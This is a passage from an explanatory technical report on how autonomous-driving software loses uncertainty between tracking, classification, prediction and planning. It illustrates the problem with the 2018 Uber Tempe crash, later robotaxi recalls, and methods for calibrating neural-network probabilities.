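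Weng and colleagues then kept several of the best-scoring assignments instead of one and made predictions from each. Prediction error fell by up to 34.2% on nuScenes, and by up to about 70% in cases with tracking errors. Their measure counts only the predicted path closest to the actual one, so it does not show that the method gave each path the right probability. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* (2022) removed the assignment step and gave the predictor the table of similarities between detections in successive frames. This cut prediction errors by up to 60.2% compared with standard pipelines.

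A more recent approach keeps one track but tells the predictor how doubtful it is. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, use a softmax to turn matching costs into weights w for the candidate detections. If candidate k has position μ_k and position uncertainty Σ_k, and μ is the weighted average position, the total uncertainty is

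$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

The first term covers uncertainty about where each candidate is, and the second covers uncertainty about which candidate is correct. If two candidates are 2 m apart with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second term adds a variance of 0.96 m², or a standard deviation of about 1 m. The average position is 0.8 m from the more likely candidate, at a point where the detector found nothing. The predictor receives an uncertain position but no indication that there are two separate possibilities.

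Da Silva Martins and colleagues found that uncertain inputs improved all three predictors they tested. They used pedestrian video, not driving data, and did not claim that the weights were calibrated.

### Keeping low-score detections

Trackers can soften the detector's score threshold without treating every weak detection as a new object. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, illustrate the problem with a person who passes behind someone else. The person's detection score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, so a tracker with a threshold of 0.5 loses them. ByteTrack processes each frame as follows:

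1. It divides the detections into high and low scores, with a default threshold of 0.6.
2. It predicts where each existing track should be now.
3. It matches high-score detections to tracks.
4. It tries to match low-score detections to the remaining tracks. This step uses only the overlap with the predicted position, because the appearance of a hidden or blurred object is unreliable.
5. It deletes low-score detections that still have no match, and starts new tracks from unmatched high-score ones.

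Tracks without a match stay in memory for 30 frames in case the object reappears.

A weak detection is much more likely to be real where an existing track predicts a pedestrian than where no track predicts an object.

Zhang and colleagues compared ByteTrack's method with SORT, an older tracker that also predicts motion but discards low-score detections. On video of pedestrians in streets, ByteTrack's method reduced identity switches from 291 to 159. It also raised an accuracy score that penalizes misses, false alarms and identity switches from 74.6 to 76.6. When they added only the step that uses low-score detections to seven other trackers, the same score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

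Its benefit in driving is harder to isolate. On BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, ByteTrack missed 92,805 objects in the validation data, compared with 108,614 for the previous best tracker. It also produced fewer false alarms but more identity switches, 9,140 compared with 6,262. However, ByteTrack used a strong new detector called YOLOX, which may explain much of the improvement. Comparing ByteTrack with SORT on the same videos doesn't isolate the benefit either, because SORT used a motion model that Zhang and colleagues removed from ByteTrack after finding that it failed in driving scenes.

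The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes ByteTrack and its derivatives as central to state-of-the-art tracking. *Occlusion-Aware SORT* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate matching stage for low-scoring detections. When one of these matches a track, the tracker multiplies its overlap with the predicted position by the share of the object that was visible, and uses the result to weight the detection when updating the position. If the overlap is 0.6 and half the object was hidden, the new position is based 30% on the detection and 70% on the tracker's own prediction.

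Adding Li and colleagues' full method to four other trackers raised HOTA, a standard tracking score, by an average of 2.08 points. They tested it on video of dancers, athletes and pedestrians. Its depth estimate assumes a camera pointed down at people on flat ground, so the result may not carry over to a moving car.

ByteTrack's main weakness with hazards that appear suddenly is its rule for starting tracks. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van and scores 0.3 in every frame never gets a track, so prediction and planning receive no information about the pedestrian. *GRACE* (2026), which tracks pedestrians with fixed cameras, likewise requires a higher score to start a track (0.5) than to continue one (0.3).

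A softer rule would start a provisional track with a low probability of existence and update it in each frame. Suppose weak detections occur in 60% of frames when a pedestrian is present and in 10% when the road is empty. Each weak detection then multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by six. If the odds start at 1 to 100, one detection raises the probability to about 6%, which could justify easing off, and three in a row raise it to 68%. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but a reflective sign may produce the same false detection in every frame, so the real probability should rise more slowly.

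### Voting on labels

Once software is tracking an object, it can steady the object's label by choosing the most common one in recent frames. This prevents the car's plan from jumping each time the label flickers, but it can also make a persistently uncertain label look certain. If a network gives "car" 55% and "pedestrian" 45% in five successive frames, all five are labelled "car" and the 45% probability of a pedestrian is lost.

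In the Lyft data, the top label changed for 2.1% of tracked objects. Ivanovic and colleagues tried to correct these switches with a majority vote over five frames, or half a second, but it corrected only 1 to 3% of them because most wrong labels lasted too long. In one case, the software classified a pedestrian as a car while they were waiting to cross less than 10 m from the vehicle.

A longer vote would remove more errors but also delay corrections. Even a five-frame vote needs three frames to adopt a new label. At Lyft's ten frames per second, that takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m.

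Averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes would preserve the 45% in the example above. It would have made little difference to Lyft's data, where almost all the class probabilities were 0 or 1. An auditor should log the probabilities for each frame before any smoothing and check whether they show any uncertainty that averaging could preserve.

### The top label passed to prediction

The prediction module often receives only an object's most likely class, and many predictors depend on that label. Some use separate network components for each class, so the label determines which components run. The label can also limit which movements can be predicted. Ivanovic and colleagues describe a common vehicle model in which the vehicle cannot move sideways, whereas their pedestrian model allows movement in any direction. If a pedestrian is labelled "car", the vehicle model rules out a sidestep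 into the road.

The software could instead run the predictor for every class and weight each result by that class's probability, but the number of predicted paths would then grow with the number of classes. Passing on one label takes less computation, and engineers can test each class separately.

The Tokyo measurements suggest how much useful information this discards. The top label from the classifier behind the Tokyo dataset, PUP, was right 96.8% of the time, but the right label was among the top two 97.7% of the time and among the top three 99.2%.

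When the classifier's top label was wrong, the correct label ranked second or third in three quarters of cases. It ranked second in only 28%, so passing along just the top two labels would still leave out the correct one in most of these cases. HAICU, a predictor that Ivanovic and colleagues tested on PUP, takes the classifier's whole list as input.

These percentages do not measure how many dangerous mistakes a longer list would prevent. The classifier mostly confused similar classes, such as bicycles and motorcycles, which may matter less than confusing a pedestrian with a car. A correct class ranked third is also of limited use if its probability is badly wrong.

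A wrong label does more damage when other information depends on it. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history each time its classification changed.

### One future out of several

A predictor may return several possible futures for each road user, but the planner may use only the most likely one. Engineers have a strong reason to simplify this way, because one future per vehicle leaves only one combination to check. If ten nearby vehicles have three possible futures each, there are 59,049 combinations, and each additional vehicle triples the number.

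Benchmarks can encourage this simplification. Two of the standard measures Ivanovic and colleagues report, average and final displacement error, compare only the most likely predicted path with the path actually taken. A predictor can do well on both while giving inaccurate probabilities to every other path.

A planner that uses random samples of the future can still miss unlikely events. If an oncoming car has a 3% chance of turning, there is a 54% chance (0.97^20) that none of 20 independent samples contains a turn. The planner would need 99 samples for a 95% chance that at least one contains a turn. It is usually better for the predictor to list the distinct futures with their probabilities, so that a rare turn is always included.

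A planner that has time to check only a few predicted futures should choose them by likely harm as well as probability, for example by ranking them by the product of the two. A 3% chance that another car turns across the vehicle's path matters more than a 20% chance that it changes into a lane the vehicle is not using. An auditor can test whether the planner's current choice is safe by counting how often a road user followed a path that the predictor had listed but the planner had ignored.

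### End-to-end networks

End-to-end networks can remove some of these cuts, but joint training does not guarantee it. Weng and colleagues describe an early system that trained tracking and prediction together but still passed on only one set of tracks. Ivanovic and colleagues discuss MultiXNet, another early network, which predicted separate paths for each class. Its planner then had to handle all of those paths or choose one class, and choosing one moved the hard classification to a later stage.

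In recent designs such as Waymo's, embeddings can preserve information about a 3% chance of a turn that these cuts would otherwise remove. Training tends to preserve that information only if it improves the outputs that the developers reward. If nearly all the training examples show cars going straight, a network can do well on average while almost ignoring the possibility of a turn.

A small probability can also disappear at the network's output. Suppose that in 97% of similar recordings the driver continued at 10 m/s, and in the other 3% the driver slowed to 4 m/s. A network that produces a single speed and learns by minimizing squared error will output the average, 9.8 m/s. That speed barely slows the car and matches neither group of drivers.

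Other networks score many candidate trajectories and select the one with the highest score. Depending on what the scores mean, this may also discard probabilities that matter. If the scores estimate what a human driver would do, choosing the highest reproduces the majority's behaviour. If 30% of careful drivers would slow down in a given scene and 70% would carry on, the car would carry on every time, even if slowing down had the lower expected loss.

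If the scores instead estimate expected cost over all plausible futures, choosing the best trajectory discards no information that the decision needs. In the turning example, the network would compare an expected cost of 60 units for carrying on with 4 for slowing, and slow down. The hard choice then comes at the end of the chain, as McAllister and colleagues recommended. But if the network scores every candidate against only one predicted future, it discards the possibility of the turn before comparing the candidates.

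These differences are hard to see from outside. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that end-to-end methods use class probabilities only implicitly, which makes it difficult to change one and observe the effect. Developers can log the scores of all candidate trajectories, including those the car did not follow, but they also need to test behaviour. In simulation, they could gradually make an oncoming car look more likely to turn by moving it towards the turning lane or slowing it down. A planner that uses small probabilities should start to slow down while the oncoming car is still most likely to go straight. If the planner keeps a constant speed until a turn becomes more likely than not and then slows sharply, the network probably contains a hard classification.

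## The 2018 Tempe crash and later incidents

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the software's labels for the woman and its predictions of her path in the final seconds before impact.

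### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing from the median on the SUV's left, at a place with no crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
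| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

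Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for the pedestrian conflicted with the SUV's. The software then planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, having slowed gradually only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

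### How the labels hid her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal assigned according to its label. For example, the software could assume that an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

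The woman's past positions could have corrected these assumptions, because they showed her moving sideways across the lanes. But each time an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label, so it had no past movement from which to predict that she would cross. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to record a short history, as "vehicle" did between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane.

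The NTSB's road measurements allow a rough estimate of the movement recorded in Elaine Herzberg's erased tracking history. She covered about 30 feet across the road in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace of 5.4 feet per second. At that pace she would enter the SUV's lane about 1.3 seconds before the SUV arrived. A program that kept her past positions and assumed she would continue in the same direction could have predicted this several seconds ahead, whether it classified her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle.

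With an early prediction, mild braking would have helped. If the SUV had begun braking at 2 m/s² when it was 3.9 seconds from impact, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later than it did, at roughly 23 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 m away and could still have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding Uber's limits on automated braking. These estimates leave out the time the brakes take to respond.

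### One second without braking

Uber limited automated braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. The software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit. It first held back braking for one second, a period called "action suppression", while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this period began.

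Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Needless hard braking does cause crashes, as it did for Cruise, but Uber's design imposed the delay when the car had the least time to react.

If the hazard remained after one second, the software checked whether the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked; otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. In an expected-cost calculation, this amounts to assigning no value to reducing the speed at which the car hits a person from 40 mph to 20. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

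In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel at 0.02 seconds and braked only after the collision.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. By a rough calculation, if the SUV had begun braking 1.2 seconds before the crash under the original jerk limit, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Most of the time available for braking had already passed because the system had failed to predict her path.

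### What the investigation establishes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators a few months earlier.

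The investigation also found that the software erased an object's history when its label changed, and that it never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The published table contains labels but no class probabilities, so the investigation does not establish that an argmax discarded a useful probability of "pedestrian". The frequent switching might mean that two classes had nearly equal scores, but it does not prove this, because labels also switched in Lyft's driving data, where the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

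Better calibration would not have fixed the prediction rules. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It might still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it detected them continuously and kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Suppose perception had passed on well-calibrated probabilities of 40% for "vehicle", 30% for "bicycle", 20% for "other" and 10% for "pedestrian", and prediction had applied the same rules without Herzberg's past positions. It would have predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane, that an unknown object would stay still, and that a pedestrian had no goal of crossing. The computed collision probability would have been zero for all four classes until she reached the SUV's lane.

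Passing on the probabilities might still have helped indirectly, because a tracker that updates class probabilities has no single label whose change could erase an object's history. This is an inference about a different design, however. Keeping the history regardless of the label would have been a simpler change.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its revised software kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit, and allowed emergency braking even when it could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it.

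The company then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version correctly classified the woman at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before that impact and avoided the collision. The simulation tested only one crash, which the engineers already knew about, and the new software included several changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

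Uber also began leaving Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking on. During the crash trip they had been off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 simulations, because slowing the SUV gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

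Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car. The result does not show how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.

### Later recalls

Companies that recall vehicles or software in the United States file a description of the defect with NHTSA. In several filings about automated cars, companies identified a wrong classification, prediction or cost assignment.

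In Cruise's most serious crash, the software misclassified the collision itself. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

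The car made this second movement because its software had the wrong position for the pedestrian and inferred the wrong kind of impact. A mislabelled lane edge in its map also kept it from detecting that it had already stopped in an acceptable place. The label given to the pedestrian was not a cause. The engineering firm Exponent, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' report, found that the software had classified her only intermittently. After a collision, however, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so an uncertain label did not make it less cautious.

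*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that while the pedestrian was crossing the robotaxi's lane, before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi accelerated by about 8 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. Koopman argues that it is risky to accelerate based on high confidence in a pedestrian's intentions, because doing so leaves less time to react to a surprise.

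The software dropped its track of her two seconds before the robotaxi hit her, though it detected her intermittently after that. It finally braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead. This fallback did not require a correct label, but it issued the brake command only 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that a command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. Koopman's criticism relies on the public version of Exponent's analysis, which is heavily redacted.

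In a Waymo crash in Phoenix in May 2024, the software underestimated the damage from a collision. A car without passengers was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) listed four conditions for such a crash: the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score", the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid.

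Waymo did not define the damage score, but it appears to be an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, a more accurate collision probability might not have prevented the crash, because if the estimated harm is close to zero, the expected harm is also close to zero, even when a collision is certain. Waymo changed the software and the map.

Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The cars might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the zone, or do both. The first is an error in weighing possible harms, and the second is a classification error.

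In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction", at speeds above 40 mph, that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would move forward, but the car stopped.

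The robotaxi acted on a prediction that the other car would pull out, so always assuming this would not have prevented the crash. Its planner needed to check whether the swerve would be safe if the car stopped. Harder braking might have been safer whether the car pulled out or stopped. Zoox gave no probabilities, so the network may have assigned too low a probability to stopping, or the planner may have used only the most likely path. The word "confident" fits the first explanation better but does not rule out the second.

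Prediction also failed when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear section of the bus had blocked the robotaxi's view of the front section. The software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even though the bus was slowing, so the robotaxi braked too late. Tests of such a system should check whether direct evidence of slowing can override an assumption about a part of the vehicle the sensors can't see.

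In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) identifies an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion as the defect. The second collision is an example of one error recurring across a fleet that shares software.

### Waymo's overall crash record

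These incidents are only part of the record. Fortune (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026) reported Waymo's own finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

That is strong evidence about injury crashes as a whole, but it reveals little about how the cars handle rare risks, because common types of crash dominate the total. Cruise estimated that its unrepaired software might have caused another crash as dangerous as the one in October 2023 once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, 270 million miles would include about 3 to 27 such collisions.

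Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance and the robotaxis had 180, a reduction of 82%. Three more crashes would change the reduction to 81.7%, and 27 more would change it to 79.3%. Even a defect that repeatedly caused severe injuries could therefore be hard to see in the total, in which a minor injury and a death count the same.

Uber's record before Tempe did not reveal the danger either. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across Uber's test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. The test car had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. But operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, whom the software was not designed to handle.

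Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. If such injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, then after five million miles without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 1.7 million miles, at 95% confidence. For a type of crash that had never occurred in 270 million miles, the same calculation gives a limit of one every 90 million miles, a distance a large fleet could cover quickly.

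Software updates weaken the evidence further. Cruise introduced the fault behind its bus collision in a release on January 12, 2023, and the collision happened ten weeks later. Miles driven with earlier versions could not have revealed that fault. A mileage total collected over several years has the same limitation because it combines many software versions.

An automated car that ignores small probabilities can also crash less often than human drivers, since it does not get drunk or look at a phone. In the turning example, carrying on despite a 3% chance of a turn leads to a collision in 0.6% of encounters, and the rest add nothing to the injury total. An auditor can find these crash-free decisions only by examining the probability the software estimated at the time, and only if that estimate is accurate enough to judge the decision by.

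## Getting usable probabilities out of a neural network

A network can understate a small probability more than a hundredfold without changing its most likely answer, so counting correct labels won't reveal the error. Some of these errors come from ordinary training, and developers introduce others deliberately to improve accuracy. Many can be corrected without retraining the network, but the right correction depends on the cause.

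### Why small outputs go wrong

Predicting the true 3% chance of a turn minimizes cross-entropy only if the network can't distinguish the 30 cars that turned from the 970 that didn't. A large network usually can distinguish them in its training data, because no two recordings are identical and it can memorize details unrelated to turning, such as a parked van. It then minimizes cross-entropy by giving every recorded outcome a probability as close to 100% as possible.

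The penalty never quite reaches zero. It is 0.0067 when the logit of the correct answer exceeds the other by 5, and 0.000045 when the gap is 10. Further training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear classifiers whose training examples can be separated without error. The weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. At that rate, the logits would be 2.5 times as large after about 32 million steps as after 1,000. The theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks, so it explains why they are overconfident better than it explains how overconfident they are.

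Developers need new recordings to detect this problem, because a network that has memorized every outcome has almost no calibration error on its training data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that the calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus the difference between the two errors, so a low error on the training data doesn't guarantee a low error on new data.

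*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows that overconfidence occurs not only in large networks but also in logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Adding a penalty generally helps, but the one that gives the best accuracy may not give the best probabilities.

Rare hazards also have few training examples. Suppose the training data contain 200 encounters in which the other car never turned, so the observed frequency of turning is zero. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compare such estimates with one that initially treats every frequency as equally plausible. After s hazards in N encounters, that estimate is (s + 1)/(N + 2), or 1 in 202 (about 0.5%) in this case. The break-even probability in the turning example was 0.05%, so the car would carry on if the estimate were zero and slow down if it were 0.5%. The second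 estimate would fall below break-even only after about 1,900 encounters without a turn. With fewer encounters, the decision depends largely on what the developer assumed beforehand.

A network's probabilities may also stop matching actual frequencies when conditions change after training, for example from dry roads to snow. Unfamiliar objects are especially difficult because softmax outputs always sum to one and include no "none of these" option. If a classifier knows only cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, it has to divide 100% among those five when a horse walks onto the road. Melotti and colleagues report that wrong decisions caused by overconfident outputs were particularly evident for objects of a class absent from training. Adding an "other" class helps only with objects similar to the ones developers put in it.

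### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

Overconfidence became a standard concern after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared networks' confidence in their top labels with how often those labels were right. The paper summarized the difference as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over groups of similar forecasts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for an older design with five layers.

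Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as networks grew deeper and wider, and when developers penalized large weights less, but they did not claim to have proved the cause. In one network, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the log loss worsened. A developer who picked the most accurate version would therefore have picked one with worse probabilities.

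Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, examined 180 image classifiers and found that the best recent ones were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident rather than overconfident on images like those they had learned from. On ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 9.4% against 3.8%).

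Hekler and colleagues suggest that the underconfidence may come from the networks' design, the large amounts of pretraining data or the techniques that discourage memorization, but they did not test these explanations. The ranking of the networks changed on four sets of medical images, so a developer can't assume that results on ImageNet will carry over to driving. The main measure in all three studies covers only the top label, so it can miss errors in a 3% probability given to another label.

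### Logits that are too large

With two possible outcomes, softmax depends only on the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the odds:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the true probability of a turn is 3%, z is −3.48. If the network's logits are 2.5 times too large, z becomes −8.69 and the reported probability falls to 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,900.

This error reverses the decision in the turning example. At 0.017%, the planner calculates an expected cost of about 0.3 units for carrying on and 1.0 for slowing, so it carries on. Even logits 2.2 times too large would bring the 3% probability below break-even. In both cases the planner applies the expected-cost rule correctly, and no argmax has discarded the low probability.

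Underconfidence instead inflates small probabilities. If the logits are 0.7 times their proper size, the network turns the 3% into 8%, and the car still slows. But the same distortion raises 0.01% to about 0.16%, three times the break-even value, so the car also slows when it doesn't need to.

### Extra hazards in the training data

A hazard that occurs in 0.1% of encounters contributes little to the average training penalty, so developers often include more examples of it, for instance until they make up 10% of the training data. This helps the network learn what the hazard looks like, but it also makes the network overestimate how often the hazard occurs.

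We can undo the second effect if the added examples resemble real hazards. Let π be the hazard's true frequency on the road, π′ its frequency in the training data, and p′ the probability that the network reports. The corrected probability p satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p'}{1-p'} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

Here the true odds of a hazard are 0.001/0.999 and the training odds are 0.1/0.9, so the last factor is about 0.009. An output of 50% has odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.009, or a true probability of about 0.9%. An output of 3% becomes 0.03%, which is below break-even. The network's output would have to be about 5.5% before slowing was worthwhile.

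With more than two classes, we multiply each reported probability by π/π′ for its class and rescale the results to sum to one. This is the same as adding ln(π/π′) to each logit. For data with bell-shaped distributions, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) likewise derive in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that class frequencies enter the logits only as added logarithms.

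Developers also need the correction when they keep the original examples but count each hazard more heavily in the training penalty. Counting a hazard 111 times raises its odds by the same factor as the resampling above. The formula fails if the extra examples are unusual, such as staged scenes in which every turning car swerves violently. The network then learns the wrong idea of what hazards look like as well as how often they occur, and no single factor will correct both.

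Some proposed replacements for softmax make a similar assumption about frequency. Melotti and colleagues recorded the distribution of logits for each class in the training data, then used Bayes' rule to turn new logits into class probabilities. One version includes the frequency of each class, but the other treats all classes as equally common. If a hazard is present 0.1% of the time and the logits give no evidence about whether it is there, the second version returns a probability of 50%. A planner that multiplied this probability by the severity of a collision would brake far too often.

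### Label smoothing

Developers also change the training labels to discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing takes a small share of the probability away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all classes. With a share of 0.1 and four classes, the target for the correct class is 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and each of the others gets 0.025. A network that learned these targets perfectly would report

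$$q_k = 0.9\,p_k + 0.025$$

where p_k is the true probability of class k. It would report 2.5% for something that never happens and 5.2% for something with a true probability of 3%. The 2.5% is 47 times the break-even probability in the turning example, so a planner that took it literally would slow for turns that were impossible.

In principle, we can recover p_k by subtracting 0.025 and dividing by 0.9, but this works poorly for small probabilities because real networks only approximate their targets. If a network outputs 2.6% for a turn, the formula gives 0.11%, about twice break-even. If it outputs 2.4%, the formula gives a negative probability. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to change the decision, though it would make no difference to the top label.

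Label smoothing is one of many attempts to improve probabilities during training. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) review these methods in *h-calibration* and find conflicting reports on whether they work. Applying any of them to a network already in use requires retraining it, which is expensive and can reduce its accuracy. When a network's small outputs matter, it is simpler to train on unsmoothed labels and correct the probabilities afterwards.

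### Using several answers

Another approach is to obtain more than one answer for the same scene. The networks in an ensemble usually share a design but start from different random weights or learn from different selections of training data. The procedure is short:

1. Train, for example, five networks.
2. Run all five on each new scene.
3. Average their probabilities for each class.

Suppose four of the networks give a turn a probability of 0.01% and the fifth, which has detected a faint cue, gives it 15%. The average is 3%, so the car slows. A majority vote would have discarded the fifth network's estimate. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities would have given 0.045%, just below break-even, so the car would not have slowed.

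Using five networks takes five times as much training and five times as much computation on the road. Their averaged probabilities are also less extreme than those of the most confident networks, so developers should check calibration again after averaging, even if each network was well calibrated alone. If the training data contained no rickshaws, all five networks may be confidently wrong about one.

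Dropout sampling runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the average of those runs as the probability. Only one network has to be trained, but with ten scenes a second and 20 runs for each, the car has to run it 200 times a second. Corbière found that dropout was a poor approximation, which is another reason to prefer an ensemble if the computer can handle one.

Evidential networks need only one run to output an amount of evidence for each class, which works like a count of past examples. In a common version, the software adds 1 to each amount and divides each result by the new total. Evidence of 96 for "straight on" and 2 for "turns" gives the turn a probability of 3/100, or 3%. Evidence of zero for both gives 50%, and the low total warns the planner that this figure reflects a lack of evidence. The developer has to train the network with a special penalty, and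 the warning works only if the network outputs low evidence for scenes unlike any it was trained on.

Grefsrud and colleagues tested this property on three artificial datasets with two classes. They compared ordinary ensembles, ensembles with a modified training penalty, dropout sampling, evidential networks and two statistical methods that do not use neural networks. All of them were reasonably well calibrated on familiar data, but none of the neural methods consistently became more uncertain as the inputs moved away from the training data. These results are enough to show that a developer shouldn't assume an ensemble or an evidential network will recognize an unfamiliar object, though Grefsrud and colleagues stress that tests on three artificial datasets can't establish how the methods would behave on a road.

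Conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels, does not by itself supply the probabilities that an expected-cost calculation needs.

### Correcting the output on held-out data

The easiest way to get usable probabilities is to correct the network's output without changing the network itself. This requires recordings that the network was not trained on, preferably from separate drives, because neighbouring frames from the same drive are almost identical.

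1. Run the finished network on these recordings, and store its probabilities together with what actually happened.
2. Choose a correction formula with a few adjustable numbers.
3. Find the numbers that give the lowest log loss on the recordings.
4. Check the corrected probabilities on other recordings.
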